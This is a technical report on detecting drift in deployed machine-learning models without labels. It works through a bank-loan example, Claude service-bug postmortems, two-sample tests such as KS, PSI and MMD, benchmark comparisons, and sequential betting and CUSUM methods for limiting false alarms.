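# Drift monitoring of deployed AI models, and disagreement among models as a sign of failure

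## What drift is and why it is hard to see without correct answers

Drift monitoring is the practice of checking whether a machine-learning model in use still works as well as it did when its owners tested it. Conditions change after a model goes into service, and the correct answers that would reveal a decline tend to arrive late. For example, a bank might use a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, to predict whether each loan applicant will default, and set the interest rate based on that prediction. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that a default comes to light only months after the lending decision. If the bank rejects an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have defaulted. The paper describes similar delays elsewhere. A fraud may be discovered only when a customer complains, and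 a subscriber's departure only after a period of inactivity.

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, in the correct answers, or in the model's behaviour. The correct answer for a case is called its label. If a bank's model goes wrong in January, the labels may not show it before the autumn, so a monitor has to rely on other signals until then.

### Three ways for the data to change

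If x is what the model receives and y is the label, then p(x) describes how often each kind of application turns up, and p(y|x) describes how often applicants of a given kind default. Their product, p(x)p(y|x), describes the data completely.

Suppose the application form records only whether the applicant paid a bill late in the past year. The bank has a reference sample, meaning cases from a period when it knew the model worked. In that sample, 20% of applicants have a late payment, and 60% of those with a late payment default, compared with 10% of everyone else. The model predicts that applicants with a late payment will default and that the rest will repay. It is wrong for 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, so its error rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 16%.

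Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, the bank launches a phone app and the share of applicants with a late payment rises to 30%, but people with a given record default as often as before.

Under label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but p(x|y), the distribution of features among people with a given label, stays the same. For example, a downturn might double the share of borrowers who default from 20% to 40%, while 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers still have a late payment on file, as before.

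Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of outcome y given input x. For example, after interest rates rise, people with a clean credit record might default 25% of the time instead of 10%, even though their applications look like last year's.

| | Applicants with a late payment | Default rate among them | Default rate among the rest | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sample | 20% | 60% | 10% | 16% |
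| Covariate shift | 30% | 60% | 10% | 19% |
| Label shift | 30% | 80% | 23% | 22% |
| Concept drift | 20% | 60% | 25% | 28% |

Label shift also changes p(y|x), as the table shows, but only in the way Bayes' rule allows. The literature has no settled names for these types of drift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) distinguishes "virtual" drift in p(x), "real" drift in p(y|x) and a mixture of both, while *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. In this report, "concept drift" always means a change in p(y|x).

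### Changes in the served system

A model's answers can get worse even when the world has not changed, because the owner has changed something. The owner may install new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), run the arithmetic at lower precision to save money, or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's text). Somebody may also introduce a bug.

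Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of answers from Claude, the company's family of language models, in August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and, after a routine change in load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third bug appeared after engineers rewrote code to fix a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which could drop the most probable next word from consideration. The rewrite exposed a compiler fault that could have much the same effect. Anthropic did not detect the decline in its own evaluations, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

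In spring 2026 quality fell again in the programming tool Claude Code, although the underlying model service had no fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a caching bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt instruction that capped the length of its replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the new instruction, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

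In both episodes users complained first, and Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback. Complaints can also increase when a model hasn't changed. The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, in *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, reports a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Between May 2023 and August 2024, for the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The standard for a good answer had changed, which loosely resembles concept drift, though votes reflect taste rather than correct answers.

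For a model like the bank's, much of the served system is the data pipeline that fills in x. Leest and colleagues give the example of a failed join between two database tables, which can fill a field with zeros. Suppose such a failure erases the late payment from half of the records that should have one. Late payments would then appear in 10% of the applications that reach the model, instead of 20%. The rate would also be 10% if the bank had attracted more careful customers.

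### Harmful and benign shifts

With more careful customers, the model's error rate falls from 16% to 13%. With the failed join, it rises to 18%, because the model now predicts repayment for a group of people, 60% of whom will default. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error rate and benign if it does not. Error rates always fluctuate a little, so a monitor needs some tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) includes this tolerance in its definition, calling a shift harmful when it raises the model's expected loss too far above the level measured under normal conditions.

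Changes in a hospital's data may or may not lower a model's performance. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, and tested it on data from each later half-year. The data changed over time, but the model's performance hardly did. When they instead trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and added more and more patients from other age groups to the test data, performance dropped clearly.

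The harm a shift causes also depends on the model. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) gives an example in which the same shift had opposite effects on two classifiers that had learned from different views of the same data. A model that never uses an applicant's age is not harmed when applicants get younger, as long as age does not affect how the fields it does use relate to default.

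Raising an alarm at every shift would make people investigate many shifts that do little or no harm. The best evidence for this comes from *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 existing detectors on models for tabular data. The paper used 14 shifts from public datasets and called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones. One detector was based on MMD, a general statistical test of whether two samples come from the same source. It raised an alarm at least 91% of the time on six of the seven harmful shifts, but it also raised one every time on five of the seven benign shifts. In the Adult dataset of incomes, the shift improved the model's accuracy by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm every time.

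If a bank gets such an alarm every week, it can't use the alarm to tell when the model has failed. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these detectors react to any movement in the inputs, whereas the error rate depends on how many cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. Their own monitor struck a better balance than the other 15, but it too raised an alarm at least 98% of the time on a benign shift in bank-marketing data.

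### How to score a monitor

Suppose the bank runs its monitor once a week, and the monitor raises 10 alarms in 200 weeks without a harmful shift. Its false-alarm rate, the frequency of alarms when nothing it should report has happened, is 5% per test. If the monitor instead judged each application separately and wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would produce 10 false flags in a week with 200 applications. Even at 5% per weekly test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of 52 independent tests is 93%.

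If 20 harmful shifts occur and the monitor flags 14, its detection rate (also called the true positive rate, or power) is 70%. If a change takes effect on 1 March and the alarm comes on 22 March, the detection delay is three weeks, or 600 applications. A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers the detection rate and lengthens the delay, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues therefore fix the false-alarm rate at 5% per test and compare detection rates at that level.

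AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose a monitor gives two wrong predictions warning scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The same measure works for whole batches of data, with shifted batches in place of failures and unshifted ones in place of successes.

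A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on what the paper counts as "nothing has happened". The monitor in *When to Trust a PFN* has a proven limit on its false alarms, which is about 7% per test for a 5% test with 50 rounds of calibration. This limit covers batches from an unchanged source but not benign shifts, so the monitor can still go off almost every time on the bank-marketing data, where the shift is benign.

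### What no monitor can see without labels

In the last row of the bank's table the error rate has gone from 16% to 28%, the largest rise of all, and the applications look the same as ever. Better statistics cannot help here. Let the monitor use everything available to it: the incoming applications, the deployed model's answers to them, and the answers of a panel of other models, as many as the bank cares to run. Each answer depends only on the application x, apart perhaps from random numbers that have nothing to do with who defaults. If p(x) and all the models stay the same, the whole body of evidence has the same probability distribution before and after the change. Any rule for raising alarms then satisfies

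P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm before the change).

The detection rate for this drift equals the false-alarm rate. A monitor with 5% false alarms per test detects the drift in 5% of tests, by chance, and adding a hundred models to the panel does not change that rate. The argument assumes that the panel is fixed. Retraining a model on this spring's repayments would give the panel information from new labels, and a language model that can search the news might retrieve reports that interest rates have risen.

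Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a broader result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know the old data completely, including its labels, and the exact p(x) of the new data. Without restrictions on the classifier, we can work out its accuracy on the new data if and only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y|x) for that data. So even a clear change in the inputs is not enough to determine how much harm it has done. In the bank's table, the rows for covariate shift and label shift have identical inputs, 30% with a late payment, but their error rates are 19% and 22%, so an estimator that has only the inputs to tell them apart cannot be right about both.

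Leest and colleagues tested two standard ways of estimating performance without labels on a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will leave. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, and assumes that p(y|x) has not changed. Its estimates of the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) were off by 0.01 on average when the researchers simulated a change in customers' behaviour. When they simulated a failed join, the estimates were off by 0.16, which is worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had happened. Optimal transport, which pairs new cases with old ones and carries the old labels over, was off by 0.05 on the failed join and 0.41 on the change in behaviour.

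How much the impossibility matters in practice depends on how often p(y|x) changes without a change in the inputs. Conditions that make more borrowers default also tend to change who applies for a loan, and practitioners rely on this. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) describes drift in a model's inputs and predictions as the usual proxy for concept drift when labels are missing. This seems reasonable, but the alarm then detects only the change in inputs or predictions, not whether p(y|x) has changed. According to Leest and colleagues, input drift correlates only weakly with loss of performance.

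### Where evidence can come from

A monitor without fresh labels can draw on three sources. It can compare the inputs and model outputs in recent data with those in the reference sample, usually by running a statistical test on successive windows of data. The bank would notice both the customers from its phone app and the failed join this way, but the comparison alone would not show which had occurred.

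The bank can test the model repeatedly on a fixed set of questions, such as the same 500 old applications every night. If some predictions differ from the previous night's, either something in the served system has changed or the model's answers vary at random, since the applications are the same. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic resolved to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. However, old applications have old labels, so a model can keep passing this test through a recession even if its predictions for new applicants get worse.

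The remaining source is other models' answers to the same new cases. When two models give different answers and only one answer can be right, at least one model is wrong, and we can know this before the label arrives. The disagreement rate, which is the share of cases on which the models differ, can therefore provide information about errors that are not obvious from the inputs alone. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models trained on the same old loan records may all make the same mistake about an applicant.

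## Comparing recent inputs and outputs with a reference sample

Without labels, the bank can still compare this week's applications with its reference sample. It would usually do this with a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of cases could have come from the same source. These tests differ in how they measure the distance between the two sets, but the procedure for using them is much the same.

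### How a window test works

The bank first chooses a reference sample, say 1,000 applications from last year. If it wants to test the model's outputs, it should leave out the applications it trained the model on, because models tend to be more confident about cases they have already seen. It must also decide whether to keep the reference fixed. With a fixed reference, ordinary growth in the business will eventually look like drift. A reference that moves forward, such as the previous quarter, avoids this, but a change spread over two years may be too small to notice in any single comparison.

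The bank then collects a window of recent cases. At 200 applications a week, a window of 1,000 takes five weeks to fill. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows generally improved detection but also delayed it, because the monitor has to wait for the window to fill and then needs time to compute.

The third step is to compute a distance between the window and the reference, and the fourth is to decide how large a distance justifies an alarm. Two samples from the same source always differ a little, so the bank needs to know how large the distance gets by chance. It can find out by shuffling. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, compared 200 reference chest X-rays with 200 recent ones. They pooled all 400, split them at random into two groups of 200, computed the distance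 between the groups, and repeated this 999 times. If b of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999).

The p-value is the probability of a distance at least this large when nothing has changed. With b = 9, it is 0.01. If a bank raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.05, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, so false alarms will accumulate if the bank repeats the test every day.

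Shuffling assumes that the cases are independent. If one patient contributes ten of the X-rays in the window, the window contains less information than the same number of independent X-rays would, and the false-alarm rate can exceed 5%.

### Testing one quantity at a time

For a numerical field such as income, the bank can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which dates from the 1930s. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference applicants who earn at most z, and F_new(z) the same share in the recent window. The distance is the largest gap between them at any income:

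D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|.

Suppose 42% of reference applicants and 51% of recent applicants earn at most €30,000, and the gap is no larger at any other income. Then D = 0.09. For samples of n and m cases, the threshold at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). With 1,000 reference cases and one week of 200 applications, the threshold is 0.105, so the test raises no alarm. If the bank waits until the window holds 1,000 applications, the threshold falls to 0.061 and the same gap raises an alarm. The test doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution of incomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends it as a general-purpose test that suits moderate sample sizes best.

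If the bank tests 20 fields of the application form at the 5% level, it has 20 chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a field raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the round at or below 5%, but the bank will miss more small shifts.

For categories, the standard choice is the chi-square test. Suppose a second model at the bank sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk. In the reference period the shares were 50%, 30% and 20%, and in the latest window they are 40%, 30% and 30%. If Oᵢ is the number of cases observed in category i and Eᵢ the number that the reference shares would lead us to expect, the statistic is

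X² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ.

With 1,000 cases in the window, the bank expects 500, 300 and 200 but observes 400, 300 and 300. The statistic is 10,000/500 + 0 + 10,000/200 = 70, which is far above the alarm threshold of 5.99 for three categories at the 5% level. With 50 cases in the same proportions, the bank expects 25, 15 and 10 but observes 20, 15 and 15. The statistic is then 1 + 0 + 2.5 = 3.5, which is too low to trigger an alarm.

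This calculation assumes the reference shares are known exactly. If they come from a sample as small as the window, the bank should instead compare both samples with their pooled shares. The statistic is then 31 with 1,000 cases in each sample and 1.6 with 50 in each, so both conclusions stay the same.

### The population stability index

Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. With qᵢ for the reference share of category i and pᵢ for the recent share,

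PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

For a numerical field, the bank first divides the values into bins, often ten. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary thresholds for the population stability index, which come from a textbook author named Lewis. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, still lists cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.2.

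For the risk model, PSI = (−0.1) × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 + 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.022 + 0.041 ≈ 0.063. A PSI this low is usually taken to mean little has changed, although the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half, from 20% to 30%.

| Cases in the window | PSI | Chi-square | p-value | Alarm by PSI above 0.1 | Alarm by chi-square at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.063 | 3.5 | 0.17 | no | no |
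| 200 | 0.063 | 14 | 0.0009 | no | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 70 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | no | yes |

When the shares change only a little, PSI is approximately the chi-square statistic divided by the number of cases, which is 0.07 here. An alarm at PSI above 0.1 is therefore roughly equivalent to an alarm at a chi-square above 5 when the window has 50 cases, and above 100 when it has 1,000. If nothing has changed, the alarm goes off by chance about 8% of the time with 50 cases and almost never with 1,000. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use the customary cut-offs without reference to the rates of false alarms or missed changes. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) finds that in small samples these cut-offs too often lead a bank to rebuild its model.

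Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on the Adult dataset of incomes, drawing every day's cases from the reference data so that any alarm was false. PSI, with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day and on 29 days with 100. The average fell to 12 days with 150 cases and fewer than two with 200. The chi-square approximation predicts fewer false alarms. With 100 cases, a ten-bin field should exceed 0.2 about 2% of the time, so even if any of the dataset's 14 fields could raise the alarm, it should have gone off on about one day in five. Rare categories are a likely reason for the excess, because PSI becomes infinite when a category appears in only one of the two samples.

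The chi-square test, by contrast, can flag trivial shifts when the sample is large. A company with a million cases a day would get a statistic of 28, far above the threshold, if the shares moved from 50/30/20% to 49.8/30/20.2%. The p-value depends on the sample size as well as the size of the shift, so it can be tiny for a trivial change or large for a serious one. Reporting the change itself with its margin of error is more informative. With 1,000 cases, the share of high-risk applicants is 30% give or take 3 points, clearly above the old 20%. With 50 cases, it is 30% give or take 13 points, so the true share might still be 20%. Neither estimate shows whether the model makes more mistakes.

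### Testing many features together

Separate tests can miss a change in how fields combine. Incomes and loan amounts might each keep their old distribution while applicants with low incomes begin to ask for the large loans. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It needs a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two cases are, commonly

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity declines, and a typical choice is the median distance between cases. With x and x′ for two reference cases and y and y′ for two recent ones,

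MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 between reference cases, 0.7 between recent cases, and 0.6 between a reference case and a recent one. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is then 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3. If both sets came from the same source, the three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero. The threshold usually comes from repeatedly shuffling cases between the two sets and recomputing MMD². The test becomes slow for large windows because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cases. The result also depends on the kernel, the function used to measure similarity.

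A classifier can learn which differences between the samples to look for. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The bank takes equal numbers of reference and recent applications, labels the reference ones 0 and the recent ones 1, and mixes them. It trains a classifier on one part of the mixture to tell the two groups apart, then measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its accuracy stays near 50%. In that case, the accuracy on n held-out applications is approximately normally distributed with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

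Suppose the bank has 1,000 applications of each kind, trains on 1,600 and holds out 400. The standard deviation is 2.5 points, so an accuracy above 54.1% raises an alarm at the 5% level. If the bank had held out only 100, the accuracy would have to exceed 58.2%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the detection rate for a classifier whose true accuracy is 1/2 + ε:

detection rate ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

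where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 5% test. A classifier with a true accuracy of 56% would detect the shift 78% of the time with 400 held-out cases and 33% of the time with 100. Holding out more cases leaves fewer for training, which may lower the accuracy itself, so the bank has to strike a balance. The method has a practical advantage after an alarm: the bank can look at the applications that the classifier most confidently recognised as new, and see what is different about them.

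### Testing the model's outputs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and texts vary in length. Tests lose much of their power in so many dimensions, because most of the variation is unrelated to the shift. A classifier reduces each image or text to a few probabilities, which the owner already has.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months it predicts pneumonia at about that rate, but in January it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The model is the same, so the X-rays must have changed. The paper's method, black-box shift detection, applies a two-sample test to the model's outputs and requires no access to its internals.

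Under label shift this test has a firm justification. If the distribution of X-rays among people with a given label stays the same, so does the probability that the model gives prediction ŷ to someone with label y. The new share of each prediction is then

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y),

where the sum runs over the labels, p(ŷ|y) comes from old labelled data, and q(y) is the unknown new share of each label. The probabilities p(ŷ|y) form a table called the confusion matrix. If this matrix is invertible, meaning roughly that no label produces a mix of predictions that the other labels could reproduce between them, the prediction shares change if and only if the label shares change. The model need not be accurate or well calibrated, although a better model makes small shifts easier to detect.

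The bank's default model predicts default for 60% of people who will default and 10% of people who will repay. If a share d of borrowers will default, it predicts default for 0.6d + 0.1(1 − d) of them. In the reference period, d and the share of predicted defaults were both 20%. When predicted defaults rise to 30%, the bank can solve for d and get 40%. But this estimate assumes a label shift. Under the covariate shift from the phone app, predicted defaults also rise to 30%, but only 25% of borrowers will default.

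Reducing an image to a few outputs also discards information. If a scanner fault makes the pneumonia model miss some patients and wrongly flag as many others, the share of positive predictions stays at 5%, and a test on that share will not detect the fault.

### The first large comparison

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these tests on two standard sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. It simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotated and enlarged images, adversarial changes and the removal of images from one class. The shifts affected 10%, 50% or all of the recent images, in windows of 10 to 10,000 images. Each test ran at the 5% significance level on raw pixels, a compressed version of the image or the outputs of a classifier. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that some combinations of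 test and image representation detected.

| What the test compares | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | KS for each class, Bonferroni | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS for each pixel, Bonferroni | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Predicted class | Chi-square | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old or new, by a trained classifier | Accuracy against 50% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

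Output probabilities worked best overall, even though many of the shifts were not label shifts. Reducing them to the predicted class made detection considerably worse, since a model can become less sure of its answers without changing them. The researchers were surprised that simple tests on each dimension did about as well as MMD, despite the heavy correction. The classifier that separates old images from new needed more data than the other methods because it has to learn the difference first.

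Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the shift. With 1,000 images, the KS test on output probabilities detected strong noise 87% of the time, but the faintest noise only 10% of the time. When a shift affected a tenth of the images, 1,000 images were enough to detect it 54% of the time.

Two of the detected shifts were harmless, meaning they did not make the classifier less accurate. In one, the reference images showed 100 objects from one side and the recent images showed them from the other. The other shift was in MNIST itself, between the training and test sets, which researchers had assumed to be interchangeable. The sixes in the test set were slightly more upright and open, and the difference had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues proposed labelling the cases that most clearly look new and checking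 the model on those. This requires some labels, but far fewer than a full evaluation.

### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

Simulated noise is a crude substitute for the changes that occur in hospital data. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied changes that occurred naturally in 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, taken between 2016 and 2020. A classifier looked for 14 findings in each image. The researchers repeatedly drew 500 X-rays from each of two 30-day periods separated by a 30-day gap, then applied MMD to the classifier's outputs together with a compressed version of each image.

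The arrival of COVID-19 at the hospitals in March 2020 was obvious to the radiologists, but it hardly changed the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings. The MMD test detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, each after a delay.

The classifier had not necessarily failed. Its average AUROC across the 14 findings was about the same as before, so the shift was benign by that measure. But COVID-19 was not one of those findings, so the stable average was little evidence that the classifier worked well for patients with the new disease. Averages can also hide changes in individual findings. When Kore and colleagues experimentally increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more.

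Performance tracking can miss harm too, if the cases checked no longer represent the patients. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women every month, in line with its patient population. If 83 of the men's alerts and 8 of the women's are correct, 9% are wrong. If the population became 90% women, a monthly check of the same mix would still show 9%, while the true share would be about 19%. A test on the inputs would detect that the sample no longer matched the patients.

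In the same study, the test's sensitivity varied with the patients' age and the window size. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger it, but the increase had to reach 30% for patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When they added male patients, the test never produced a p-value below 0.1 with a window of 500 images, but it detected a 40% increase with a window of 4,000. A small clinic might need months to take that many X-rays.

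### How often benign shifts raise an alarm

Since 2018, researchers have tested the same methods on shifts whose effect on the model they measured. Nguyen and colleagues compared 15 detectors on tabular data, including MMD and black-box shift detection on the model's output probabilities. With 128 cases per window and thresholds set for 5% false alarms per test on unchanged data, the output test raised an alarm in 53% of tests on average across the seven benign shifts, and in 88% across the seven harmful ones. For MMD the averages were 83% and 94%. The output test thus raised about a third fewer needless alarms than MMD but missed harmful shifts slightly more often. On the Adult data, however, it raised an alarm every time, even though the shift made the model more accurate.

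Badea and colleagues tested a more clearly benign shift. In two public chest X-ray classifiers, they altered the internal representation (the list of numbers that the last layer turns into outputs) only in directions that don't affect the outputs. The outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places, so the change could not do any harm. MMD on the representation raised an alarm in all six trials, while MMD on the outputs raised none.

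They also applied 30 ordinary distortions, such as blur, rotation and changes in brightness. The test on the representation raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on the outputs in 52%. On undistorted images, each raised an alarm once or twice in 30 tests, which is consistent with the intended false-alarm rate of 5%. Two monitors with the same false-alarm rate on unchanged data can therefore differ greatly in how often they react to a harmless shift.

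The researchers repeated the experiment with two better classifiers because both of the original ones had scored below the quality level set in advance. The representation test again flagged all six harmless changes, and the output test flagged none. When the researchers shifted the outputs directly, the representation test missed all six shifts, but the output test detected the four larger ones, which had made the model's probabilities less accurate.

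In the main experiment, the shift in the average output probability was the best guide to how much worse the model's probabilities became, which favours testing outputs when the quality of those probabilities is the concern. The MMD on the representation was the better guide to the loss of AUROC. Badea and colleagues suggest that if only the representation has changed, the hospital should check its scanners and image processing. They suggest that a signal validated against actual errors can justify human review or a return to an earlier model.

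## Keeping false alarms under control when monitoring never stops

Daily tests produce false alarms even sooner than the weekly ones. If the bank runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every day on new applications and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

If successive windows overlap, the tests are no longer independent and the exact figure changes, but false alarms still accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of zeros and ones with a mean of 0.6. They computed a textbook lower bound that should be above the true mean 10% of the time. The bound met that standard at any single sample size. But when they recomputed it as each stream grew to 1,000 cases, the share of streams where it had been above the true mean at least once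 soon passed 10%.

The bank could make each test stricter. For a 30-day trial, the Bonferroni correction gives each day a level of 0.17%. If monitoring has no end date, the levels have to add up to 5% over infinitely many days. One schedule gives day i a level of 0.05 × 6/(π²i²), which is 3% on the first day, 0.003% on day 30 and 0.00002% after a year. By then, an alarm requires a deviation about three times as large as in an ordinary 5% test.

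The bank has two better options. It can require a long average time between false alarms, known as the average run length, so that false alarms still happen eventually, but not often. Or it can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Statisticians call a test with such a limit anytime-valid, because the bank can check the result after every case and stop whenever it likes.

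### A test that works by betting

Suppose the bank also has a model that screens payments for fraud. Its error rate should be at most 10%, and staff check every answer within a day. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is higher. Each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.8, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. At a true error rate of 10%, the expected factor is

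0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At a lower error rate the gambler loses on average.

The bank raises an alarm if the gambler's wealth reaches 20. To see how often this happens by chance, let the gambler stop at that moment. No sequence of fair or unfavourable bets can raise expected wealth above its starting value of 1. If wealth reached 20 with a probability above 5%, its expected value would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939:

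P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The limit covers the whole run, even if the run never ends. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale, so the word appears in the names of many of these tests.

Suppose the error rate rises to 30%. Wealth grows by multiplication, so its logarithm is easier to follow. The logarithm rises on average by 0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 = 0.153 per case. For wealth to reach 20, its logarithm has to rise by ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 20 cases.

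The two factors come from the formula 1 + λ(e − 0.1), where e is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and the stake λ is 2. Any stake between 0 and 10 gives a valid test, but a high stake reliably detects only a large rise in the error rate. If the error rate rises to just 15%, a gambler with λ = 2 will usually go broke. With λ = 0.5 at the same error rate, the factors are 1.45 and 0.95, and wealth reaches 20 after about 250 cases. The bank doesn't know how far the error rate will rise, so practical methods adjust the stake as answers come in. The test stays valid as long as the gambler sets each stake before seeing the next answer.

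### CUSUM and the cost of a quiet start

While the error rate stays at 10%, the bets are fair on average, but the logarithm of wealth still falls by about 0.098 per case, so typical wealth after 1,000 such cases is about e⁻⁹⁸. If the error rate then rises to 30%, the gambler must first recover that loss.

CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this. In betting terms, it tops the gambler's wealth up to 1 whenever it falls below 1. These top-ups are free money, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and the alarm threshold has to be higher. Lorden proved in 1971 that with a threshold of c, the average run length is at least c cases. A threshold of 20,000 therefore gives at least 20,000 cases between false alarms on average, or 100 weeks at 200 payments a week.

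The table shows roughly how many cases each method needs to detect a rise from 10% to 30%, using the same bets.

| Quiet cases before the rise | Betting test, alarm at 20 | CUSUM, alarm at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 65 |
| 100 | 84 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 661 | 65 |

CUSUM is slower at the start and much faster later. But even if false alarms are 100 weeks apart on average, one can come early. If they arrive at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is about 40%.

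### Tracking the error rate with a tolerance

The fraud example takes the acceptable error rate as given. Usually the bank only has an estimate from a labelled reference sample, and it may not care about small rises. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for both. They compute an upper confidence bound U on the error rate in the reference data and choose a tolerance ε. As labels arrive, they update a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the average error rate since deployment, and they raise an alarm as soon as

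Lₜ > U + ε.

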